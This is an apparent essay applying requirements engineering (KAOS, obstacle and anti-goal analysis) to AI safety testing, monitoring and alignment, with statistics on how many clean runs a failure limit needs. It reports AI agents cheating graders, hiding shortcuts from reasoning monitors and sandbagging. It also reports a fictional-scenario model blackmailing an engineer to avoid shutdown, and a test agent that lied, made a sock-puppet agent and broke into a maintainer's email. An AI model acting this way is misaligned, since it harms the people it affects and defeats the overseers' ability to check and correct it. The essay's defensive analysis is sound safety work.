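To find out what a model can do, testers turn off its safeguards and give it as much help as they can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test, in which both models got through a realistic company network with no planted weaknesses. One such success shows that a model violates a requirement that it be unable to do the task. Failures are much weaker evidence that it meets the requirement, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools, or may have underperformed on purpose. Anthropic's 2025 report says the company lacked high confidence in its attempts to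 bring out its model's sabotage abilities.

A requirement on what a model tends to do is about how often it does something nobody asked for. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity exercises in which language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack could reach a real target. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. With them on, a low count of attacks might only have shown that the classifiers worked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

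Safeguards need to be tested against people who try to get past them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That chance was 2.9% for attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if the attempts were independent, 24 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success.

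### How many clean runs a limit needs

Suppose that a model violates a goal with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* on p is the value at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

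p ≈ 3/n

Twenty clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 14%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have needed unusual luck to see no violation. The table shows how many clean runs the team needs for stricter limits, and how long those runs take if each lasts ten hours and the team can do 1,000 at once.

| Limit | Clean runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
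| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.4 years |

Even a limit of one violation in a million runs may be too lenient for a widely used model. The limit for each run follows from how reliably the goal must be met and how often people use the system. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of any violation in a year with 10 million runs, the limit is one in a billion, and a test would need 3 billion runs without a violation.

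The series also has to be clean on the first attempt. If a model's true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a violation. If the team responds to each failed series by making a change that doesn't affect the rate and rerunning the series, it has a 40% chance of a clean series within ten attempts. Reporting only that last series would wrongly suggest that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The team should report every series, or at least fix the number of attempts in advance.

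Layers make a strict limit easier to test. If the model leaves its scope in 1 run in 1,000 and the gateway misses 1 in 1,000 of those violations, only one run in a million causes harm. Testing each layer's limit takes only 3,000 trials without a failure. But the gateway must be tested on violations like those the model actually produces, because it may fail on these even if it catches others.

### One in a thousand of what?

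A low limit on the chance that each action violates a goal can still allow frequent violations. If an AI agent takes 7,200 actions in each run and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the goal, about half of the runs contain a violation.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when the unit is a group of answers instead of a single answer. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get all four variants right four times each, the average fell to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers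 had to be right.

These scores measure correct answers, but the same choice arises for safe behaviour. A threshold for single tries is fine if someone checks each answer and can ask again. If one failure is enough to cause the unacceptable outcome, the threshold should apply to everything the system does over the period the goal covers.

An average over different situations can also hide a high failure rate in one of them. Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each averaged over 25 scenarios. A model with a mean of 0.8% could cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, anyone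 whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in a fifth of their runs. A safety threshold should therefore apply to the worst scenario.

The limit should also apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The model would seem to meet a limit of 5%, but the data don't rule out a rate well above it.

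### When clean runs count for less

The 3/n bound holds only if the runs are independent and representative of real use, and if the testers notice every violation. The table shows what 3,000 clean runs establish when one of these conditions fails.

| Problem | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The monitor misses half of all violations | 1 in 500 |
| The model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those | 1 in 100 |
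| The runs repeat 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model always passes or always fails a given prompt | 3 in 100 |
| The model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them | None |

Real models' errors fall between full independence and the extreme case with the 100 prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single tries correctly in Kelly and colleagues' test. If its errors were independent, it would have got all sixteen tries right in about 70% of the groups, but it did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six of its tries.

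Even testing a close variant may not reveal such a prompt. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three produced 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who chose only those three would have found little wrong, however often they repeated them. So n should count different situations rather than runs. Trying models from other companies doesn't solve the problem if they all fail on the same prompt.

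Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their results probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use. Any deliberate search for failures has this effect, including the search over weather and pedestrians in the simulated braking tests. Such a search is a good way to find obstacles, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in everyday use. Safety tests are more dangerous when they understate failures by leaving out the situations that cause trouble.

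The stated conditions have to include the prompt, because its wording alone can change the result a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more with a prompt against cheating. A 10% limit on cheating would be met or missed depending on an instruction that users may leave out.

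Testers also miss violations. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures on cheating show what its analysis tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

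Test recognition is the hardest of these problems to measure. In an example from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, a model has instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considers whether anyone could tell if it did, concludes that someone could inspect the conversation, and obeys. A test would count this as a success, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves when it infers that nobody is looking.

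In 2025, Anthropic could still argue that its evidence was sound partly because its model had limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations. That argument weakens as models become more capable. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. It may have made the newer models look worse in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident. The result still matters because the original model had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Testers would need to know how often models make this mistake in real use, and the models' written reasoning may not reveal it.

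### When the measure improves and the goal does not

A test that bears on the goal at first can stop doing so if developers train the model on the same measure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google by accident. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly.)

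Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. In a run where a penalty applied to the model's reasoning, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

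"The reasoning rarely mentions shortcuts" supports the goal "the model rarely takes shortcuts" only with an assumption that connects the two:

ShortcutTaken ⇒ ShortcutMentioned

The penalty made the assumption false more often, from about one case in nine at the start to more than one in three at the end.

A monitor that reads only the reasoning could report a modest improvement while the model took more shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the number left out would rise from 11 to 46.

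Google could see what had happened because it also looked at the solutions. Developers should keep at least one such measure out of training and test the requirement against it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Whether training ever instils the requirement is a separate question.

### Testing what surrounds the model

Ordinary software avoids most of these difficulties. A gateway that compares addresses with a list makes the same decision about a given address every time, so repeating a test adds nothing. Engineers can read the code to see which inputs it treats alike, test a few of each kind, and perhaps prove that a small program is correct for all of them. The gateway can't detect that it is being tested, and a fixed bug stays fixed unless someone changes the code again. This is another reason to assign leaf goals to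 such software.

A fixed rule blocks only what it describes. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five frontier models to cheat, and one fixed rule for their tool calls cut successful cheating by roughly 79%. Some cheating still succeeded, so a team also needs a way to notice violations that its rules don't cover.

Monitoring can check whether a trained model meets a requirement in real use. It observes the runs that matter, so it doesn't have to imitate them as a test does, and it covers far more runs than any test. The monitor itself can have a testable requirement, such as "catch 99% of planted violations within five seconds". Testers know which violations they planted, so they can count the misses, although planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

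The collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some grounds for optimism. None of its AI agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had used it. However, the collection could only include incidents that someone noticed.

User reports are easier to collect than monitoring data but can't replace it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, and a language model rated 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the uneventful runs, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They are useful for finding situations to include in the next test.

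If an outcome must not happen even once, a team can't wait to count it in real use. The team can instead count blocked attempts. Each request that the gateway blocks because its address is out of scope violates the model's leaf goal without harming anyone. The gateway's log therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model leaves its scope in real use, but not an upper limit, because the model may also have left by a route that the gateway doesn't cover.

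## When the system may have goals of its own

A team can count violations to learn how often a model breaks its leaf goal, but not whether the model was trying to meet it. Unlike a pump controller, which has no aims, an AI system with aims of its own might work against the people who built it.

Kaindl and Ferdigg's *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) addresses this problem in what they believed was the first requirements-engineering treatment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They start with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. They see both as familiar requirements problems, in which someone didn't specify a wish precisely enough. Formal logic would remove some of the ambiguity, but someone would still have to decide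 which real objects count as paperclips, and Kaindl and Ferdigg know of no general cure for incomplete specifications. Even a perfect specification wouldn't help if the system didn't intend to follow it.

### Limits and motives

They therefore ask how to build the system so that these gaps do less harm, and borrow Bostrom's two families of methods. *Capability control* limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection* shapes what it wants. Kaindl and Ferdigg expect that engineers can write most capability control as ordinary constraints, using existing theory. This is more convincing for some of Bostrom's four techniques than for others:

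| Technique | What it does | As a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Lets the system affect the world only through approved channels | Works well: the gateway in the worked derivation is an example |
| Tripwires | Shut the system down when tests detect dangerous activity | Works once someone defines "dangerous activity" |
| Stunting | Limits the system's mental abilities | Easy to write but hard to test, because a model that fails a task may still be able to do it |
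| Incentives | Put the system where good behaviour pays | Works only with an assumption about what the system wants |

Motivation selection also has four techniques. Developers could give the system its aims or rules directly, keep its ambitions narrow, give it a way to work out the right values, or start with a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent. Kaindl and Ferdigg consider these techniques much harder to turn into requirements.

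They also doubt that earlier safety research can help much, because it deals with hazards in the environment and functions that fail. That seems too pessimistic, since STPA covers harm from parts that work exactly as designed, and a system that competently pursues the wrong goal is such a part.

### The formula and what it leaves out

Kaindl and Ferdigg's formal starting point is a version of the requirements problem that Ivan Jureta and colleagues published in 2008 as an extension of Zave and Jackson's D, S ⊨ R:

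K, P |~ G, Q, A

K is the set of domain assumptions, and G contains the goals of the people who want the system. Q covers quality constraints and soft goals, and A covers *attitudes*, meaning which of these things people prefer and which are optional. Given all of these, the engineers have to find P, the plans that satisfy them.

The symbol |~ is weaker than ⊨ and means roughly "normally leads to". Suppose that K contains "staff read their alerts" and P has a program send an alert after each violation. Then someone normally reads about each violation. If the engineers learn that the whole team is on holiday, they withdraw that conclusion. With ⊨, extra information can never undo a conclusion, so they would have had to state at the start that someone is always on duty.

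Kaindl and Ferdigg welcome the weaker relation because strict proof is unrealistic. But it is a poor choice for an Avoid goal, because "normally" hides the exceptions that obstacle analysis is meant to find, and a system with goals of its own may search for them.

The formula leaves out the system's own goals, since everything in G belongs to people. Jureta and colleagues later extended the theory to adaptive systems, which detect when they are violating a requirement and switch to another configuration, but the goals still come from people. The Tropos method assigns goals to software agents, but designers choose those goals in advance. Kaindl and Ferdigg assume that a superintelligence will form new goals while it runs. They call for a theory that includes both people's goals and the system's, requires them to be aligned, and allows the system to change its own goals.

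They don't write the new formula. One simple candidate uses a set W of all the aims that the system could come to have:

K, P, w ⊨ G for every w in W

Here w is the statement that the system pursues a particular set of aims, and P describes only the other parts. If P also contained "the model follows its instructions", any w that conflicted with this would make the premises contradictory. The proof would then succeed trivially for exactly the aims people should worry about.

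Engineers can make the formula true in two ways. Capability control strengthens P until it works whatever the system's goals are, and motivation selection shrinks W.

Some later requirements research deals with capability control, such as Arora and colleagues' division of actions into free, approved and forbidden ones. Bennaceur and colleagues worked with a trained pedestrian detector, which can be wrong but has no goals. Evidence on whether anyone can shrink W comes mainly from AI developers' training experiments.

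### Is a requirement on a model really an assumption?

The same worry can be turned into an objection to using KAOS for AI at all:

1. KAOS assumes that a party with a leaf goal will try to meet it.
2. A trained model's aims result from its training, and nobody assigns them.
3. So a "requirement" on the model is really an assumption.

The first premise is only half true. KAOS users may assign a goal to a party that can observe and control what the goal refers to, which requires ability but not willingness. But in *Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde also tells engineers to record each party's wishes, avoid assigning goals that conflict with them, and prefer trustworthy parties for security goals. If engineers can't avoid depending heavily on one party, they should add *defensive goals* in case it lets them down. This advice makes sense for people. Ordinary software has no wishes, so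 KAOS users can assume that a program will do what its code requires, but they can't safely assume the same of a trained model.

Engineers could record a model's wishes too, but they would have trouble finding out what these are. They can interview an ambulance crew, but a model's answers may depend on how the question is worded. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

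Kutasov and colleagues' research also supports much of the second premise. They studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an AI agent uses. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, a condition nobody would have written into a requirement.

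However, people do assign some of the goals that lead a system to cause harm. In the blackmail scenario, the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The model reasoned that it couldn't serve them after a shutdown, so blackmail was justified. It had taken on the Achieve goal it was given but lacked the Avoid goals that should have come with it.

The conclusion still holds, because a developer can't rely on a model adopting either kind of goal. It is less damaging than it sounds, since KAOS already allows for assumptions. But an assumption about a model differs from one about an ambulance crew. If one driver ignores an order, the others probably won't, whereas every copy of a model has the same training and may fail in the same situation. However, a developer can retrain a model, and so has more influence over it than an ambulance service has over its crews.

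The most direct reply is to assign the important requirements to the parts around the model, as in the worked derivation, but some of those parts are people. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano warned that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and create confusion about who was responsible for events. Such a system would try to break assumptions such as "staff pass on nothing from the agent", and engineers need a way to plan for that.

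### Anti-goals

KAOS has a technique for this, although its author developed it with human attackers in mind. In van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, he extended obstacle analysis to obstacles that someone creates on purpose. An *anti-goal* is what such an attacker wants to achieve. His later overview gives the method in outline:

1. Negate a security goal. The result is the attacker's top anti-goal.
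2. Describe the attacker's capabilities.
3. Refine the anti-goal in the same way as an ordinary goal, by asking HOW the attacker could achieve it.
4. Stop at anti-goals that the attacker can achieve with those capabilities.
5. Add countermeasures that block them.

One example is a 2026 incident that Christiano described, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). In that account, a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute test posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its challenge. When the human maintainer blocked it, the agent lied about what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

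Suppose that the engineers had carried out the analysis beforehand. For every piece of code c, the project's security goal is:

Merged(c) ⇒ ¬Malicious(c)

"Merged" means that c has become part of the project. The negation is the top anti-goal:

◊ (Merged(c) ∧ Malicious(c))

To achieve it, the agent has to submit malicious code, and someone with the right to merge code has to accept it. The agent can do the first part alone. The second needs refining, and there are at least three ways to bring it about:

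| Anti-goal | What the agent needs | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer believes the agent's explanation | An account and a plausible story | Run the code in isolation and judge it by what it does |
| Other users seem to want the change | A second account | Count support only from people whose identity the project has checked |
| The agent merges the code as the maintainer | Access to the maintainer's accounts | Require a physical security key for every merge |

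These are alternatives, so the project has to block all three. The testers only need to block the agent's access to the outside world, because every row of the table requires it. The countermeasures also have weaknesses. For example, the agent might persuade the maintainer to use the security key, in which case the engineers would have to revisit the first row.

An ordinary search for obstacles could have found each of these problems, but probably as accidents, such as a maintainer misreading code or a password leaking. Starting from an anti-goal makes it natural to ask what the agent would try next after the first refusal. In the extended formula, this means choosing the worst w, a system that aims to make G fail.

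This also means engineers don't have to know the model's real aims. They can plan as if it wanted the outcome they fear, even if they think it doesn't. The agent on GitHub, for example, presumably wasn't hostile to the maintainer, who was an obstacle to what it was trying to do.

The weak step is describing what the system can do. If the engineers assume that the agent can't break into an email account, they stop refining there and never think of the security key. A new model may suddenly make that assumption false. For a system much more capable than its engineers, nobody could write a full list of capabilities, because it would include methods that no person has thought of.

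The attacker's knowledge matters as well, so van Lamsweerde adds operators for what each party knows. A password in a file is harmless until the attacker learns it. When the attacker is a model, it is hard to be sure what it has learned. Kutasov and colleagues used models originally trained before the blackmail scenario was published, so that the models couldn't have read about it. A published list of countermeasures could likewise end up in the next model's training text. Van Lamsweerde's group also built a program that generates proof trees showing how an attacker could achieve an anti-goal through the software under attack. The program works from the capabilities that people give it, so it too can miss attacks that rely on capabilities they left out.

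### Training the requirement in

The remaining reply is to change what the model wants, so that the assumption becomes true. Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
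|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising, because every example in that data showed the AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Explanations mattered far more than the behaviour itself. In the last row, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

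The model that learned from the advice also did best of those compared in separate automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of that training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues call near-test training risky because it leaves the problem unsolved while losing the developer a test that might have exposed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was the only other released model with near-test training. Its task of making up examples on random websites was nothing like a blackmail dilemma.

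In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This kind of improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. But Kutasov and colleagues used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless. They didn't test whether the improvement would last through tasks that reward cheating, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in such tasks.

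*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence in favour of training. AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. So optimising for a test doesn't always produce improvements limited to that test. However, Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks could already measure, and a leaf goal such as "never undermine oversight" has no comparable benchmark.

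Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A year earlier, evhub (2025) had judged most then-current models to be pretty well aligned and worried mainly about future ones. That post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, was adapted from a document for Anthropic staff.

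Kutasov and colleagues' results and Lindsey's assessment can both be right. The experiments measured behavior in fictional dilemmas and audits, while the incidents arose in long technical tasks. Anthropic had used the broader training on every released model since Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for its permitted target and attacked it. Better motives don't correct that kind of mistake. On this evidence, training is a form of *reduction*, and nobody knows how much rarer it makes the obstacle in untested situations.

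Christiano worries that the rest of the training pushes the other way. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano puts the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. According to Field, the underlying problem is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

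The forecast is a personal judgement, but a small calculation shows why the grading problem is serious. Suppose that a model can't solve a task honestly, so an honest attempt earns nothing. If it cheats, it earns 1 when the grader is fooled, which has probability q, and loses a penalty c when the grader catches it. On average, cheating earns

q − (1 − q)c

which is positive whenever c is less than q / (1 − q). If the grader catches half of all cheating, the penalty must be at least as large as the reward. If it catches one case in ten, the penalty must be 9 times the reward, and if it catches one in a hundred, 99 times. Nor does q stay fixed, because cheating that fools the grader is exactly what earns the reward. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, after which the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned, suggests how this can happen.

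Kutasov and colleagues accept that aligning the most capable models will also require rewards that are consistent with the constitution. As a goal, for every action a during training:

Rewarded(a) ⇒ ¬Violation(a)

The people who build the training tasks are responsible for this goal, not the model. They can test it by planting known violations and checking whether the grader rewards any of them. But they can take full responsibility for it only if the grader can observe every violation, and the more capable a model is, the harder its work is to check. Researchers are trying to improve oversight to keep up with more capable models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone looking for violations has less to read.

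## What the published case studies show

Backward derivation takes a lot of work, so engineers need evidence that it finds problems they would otherwise miss. Five relevant published studies cover an ambulance service, an unpiloted helicopter, a simulated car, a police tool and a safety gate for AI agents.

### An ambulance service after its failures

In 2000, van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their techniques on the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system. They reconstructed the system's goal graph from the official inquiry into its two failures in 1992, derived obstacles to the leaf goals, and compared the obstacles with what had gone wrong.

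Their tables cover two goals: that the ambulance allocated by the software is mobilised, and that the software finds out when this has happened. Between them these goals have 13 leaf goals and 35 obstacles, not counting finer causes. Eight of the 35 match something that happened in 1992:

| Responsible party | Obstacles | Matches | Events in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | 12 | 2 | No phone line was free for an order, and the software didn't catch all the incoming data |
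| Communication network | 8 | 2 | Radio congestion and blackspots |
| Ambulance crews | 8 | 4 | Crews took a different vehicle, didn't press their status buttons, or pressed them in the wrong order |
| Terminals in the ambulances | 5 | 0 | – |
| Station printer | 2 | 0 | – |

Only six different problems account for the eight matches, because radio trouble and crews taking a different vehicle each obstruct two goals.

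Van Lamsweerde and Letier conclude that their obstacles cover the problems that occurred. But they had the inquiry report, which supplied some of the goals as well as the list of failures. They give "established work practice" as one cause of a crew taking another vehicle. Someone who spent a few days at an ambulance station in 1991 could have known about this, but the study can't show that the designers would have thought of it. A fairer test would have used only documents written before the first failure.

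The 27 obstacles without a match are hard to score. Van Lamsweerde and Letier count them in the method's favour, as problems that could have occurred but didn't. Some surely could have occurred, such as an unreadable printout. But many come from asking of each message whether it was sent, reached the right place and arrived intact. A one-page checklist would probably have produced most of these, along with several of the matched obstacles.

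Regression revealed problems that a checklist would miss. One goal of the ambulance dispatch system is that an incident is resolved once a crew has intervened. Van Lamsweerde and Letier wrote down two conditions necessary for this, that every injured person gets the critical resources they need and that every injured person is admitted to a hospital. By negating these conditions and refining the results, they found two problems that looking for faults in the dispatch software would not uncover: an ambulance whose equipment is all in use on other patients, and a hospital with no free bed.

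The condition about hospitals is too strong, though, since crews can treat minor injuries on the spot. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also thank a colleague, Alessandra Russo, for pointing out an error in one of their regressions. Other engineers will make mistakes when they apply the technique by hand, since the people who developed it did.

The study also shows that an obstacle, once found, must be handled well. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, many of the reported failures resulted from a poor response to crews taking a different vehicle than the one the software chose. They propose better responses. Crews could tell the radio operator which vehicle they have taken, a device could keep an ambulance from leaving the station until its terminal shows an order, or the software could leave the choice of vehicle to the crews. The method generates such options but doesn't rank them, so the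 people running the service would have to choose.

The ambulance service originally sent ambulances only to incidents in their own division, abandoned this policy in the system that failed, and restored it in the redesign. This suggests that the policy was a sensible way to keep crews from getting lost, but the service learned this from experience rather than from obstacle analysis.

### A helicopter that was already flying

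The helicopter study is more useful as evidence that other people can apply the method. *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle* (Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues, 2006) comes from a NASA research project that was turning two small crop-dusting helicopters into autonomous aircraft. The helicopters were already flying themselves around simulated buildings, and the project kept moving tasks from the pilot on the ground to the onboard software. With each move, the software needed new rules for handling problems, including broken parts and ordinary mishaps such as a strong crosswind or a lens cap left on a camera.

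The study used manual analysis without formal logic and covered only the communications and the cameras. Two older techniques supplied most of the obstacles, so the study can't show that obstacle analysis finds more problems than they do. One technique examines what would happen if each of a program's inputs and states were missing, wrong or late. It gave 21 possible failures for one goal and 29 for another. The other was the fault tree, with a negated goal at its root.

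It was more useful for deciding what to do about the problems. Once the engineers had a possible resolution, they asked whether the software could observe and control everything the resolution mentioned. Often it couldn't. For example, the onboard memory could fill up with images, some of which the helicopter needs to land safely. One possible resolution was for the software to discard the images least likely to show the target, judging by the helicopter's position and the camera's direction, but the camera software had no access to the position data.

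Most of the new requirements came from gaps like this one, usually missing data. Letier and van Lamsweerde had formally defined the condition as one of several a party must meet to take on a goal, but here it was useful as a plain question.

Lutz and colleagues added a third question, whether the necessary equipment is installed yet. Interference from other wireless devices could cut the helicopter off from the ground. The best response was to switch to another means of communication, but the project didn't have the hardware yet, so the requirement was to return control to a human pilot until it did. This is easy to overlook in any system that changes quickly, because planned and working safeguards look the same in a diagram.

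The engineers then checked the camera requirements with a modelling tool and found that, at one point, the software could not have distinguished a dirty lens from an error in calculating distances. They also ran the new rules on a helicopter on the ground, covering a lens by hand to see how the helicopter would respond, and found no further problems. Lutz and colleagues don't give the total number of new requirements or any figures on whether later flights were safer.

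Lutz and colleagues didn't log their hours, but they report that checking the model with the people concerned and negotiating alternatives took the most effort. Van Lamsweerde had reported in 2004 that this task takes 9% of the time on a typical medium-sized project. Fault trees and similar documents made it quicker to derive the obstacles. Agreeing with the experts on what each obstacle meant and which resolutions were feasible took much longer. The work also never quite ended, since every new device, such as a laser, had its own ways of failing.

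### Repairs in a simulated car

Neither the ambulance service nor the helicopter relied on a trained model for its decisions, but the simulated car of Bennaceur and colleagues did. Its pedestrian detector had learned from COCO, a collection of photographs, and it often missed children. After identifying small pedestrians, poor contrast and fog as obstacles, they tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
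|---|---|
| A larger detector | It was more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed before fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. In fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | The detector's confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
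| Cautious braking, which starts at 30% confidence and becomes full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

They also rewrote the requirements, with explicit limits on visibility and on how long the detector may take.

The improvements are large but come from small samples. The 8% is 2 collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%. Two of the experiments that revealed the failures had 15 runs per configuration, and the one with fog had only five per type of pedestrian.

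Another problem is that the 1,000 examples show pedestrians from CARLA, the simulator that Bennaceur and colleagues also used for testing. The original detector had learned from photographs, so the look of the simulation may have caused some of its failures. The extra training may have taught it to recognise simulated children, which is less useful on a real street.

The study's explanation that the larger detector failed because it responded more slowly is also doubtful. The difference is 1.6 milliseconds per image, in which time a car going at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres. This could turn a near miss into a collision, but it is unlikely to explain repeated late braking on its own.

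Cautious braking is the most interesting repair for obstacle analysis because it limits the harm when the detector is unsure, without changing the detector or requiring anyone to know why a particular child was hard to see. However, a car that reacts at 30% confidence will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so readers can't weigh the unnecessary braking against the reduction in harm.

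It is also unclear how much the goal model contributed. Any engineer who saw the car hit children would have thought of training the detector on more examples of children. Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that their search for failures is complete, or that their results separate the effect of their method from that of the repairs. No outside stakeholders took part, and nobody applied a different method to the same car. The goal model did make the team decide which failures counted. They kept moderate fog within the conditions the car must handle, and treated extreme fog as a sign that they hadn't yet set the limits of those conditions.

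### Goals for trained models in police work

The police study has the opposite strengths, because it involved a real organisation but did not look for obstacles. Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, used KAOS to design a tool that helps a UK agency identify suspects in cases of online child sexual abuse. (Dalal Alrajeh also led the work on generating obstacles by program.)

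One case study began with interviews of 11 investigators. Two researchers then independently derived goals from the notes. They agreed on 429 goals and had to discuss another 474. They agreed least on the first three interviews, when they were still settling on terms. People can therefore derive quite different goals from the same notes, and two teams that start from the same feared outcome would probably draw different goal graphs.

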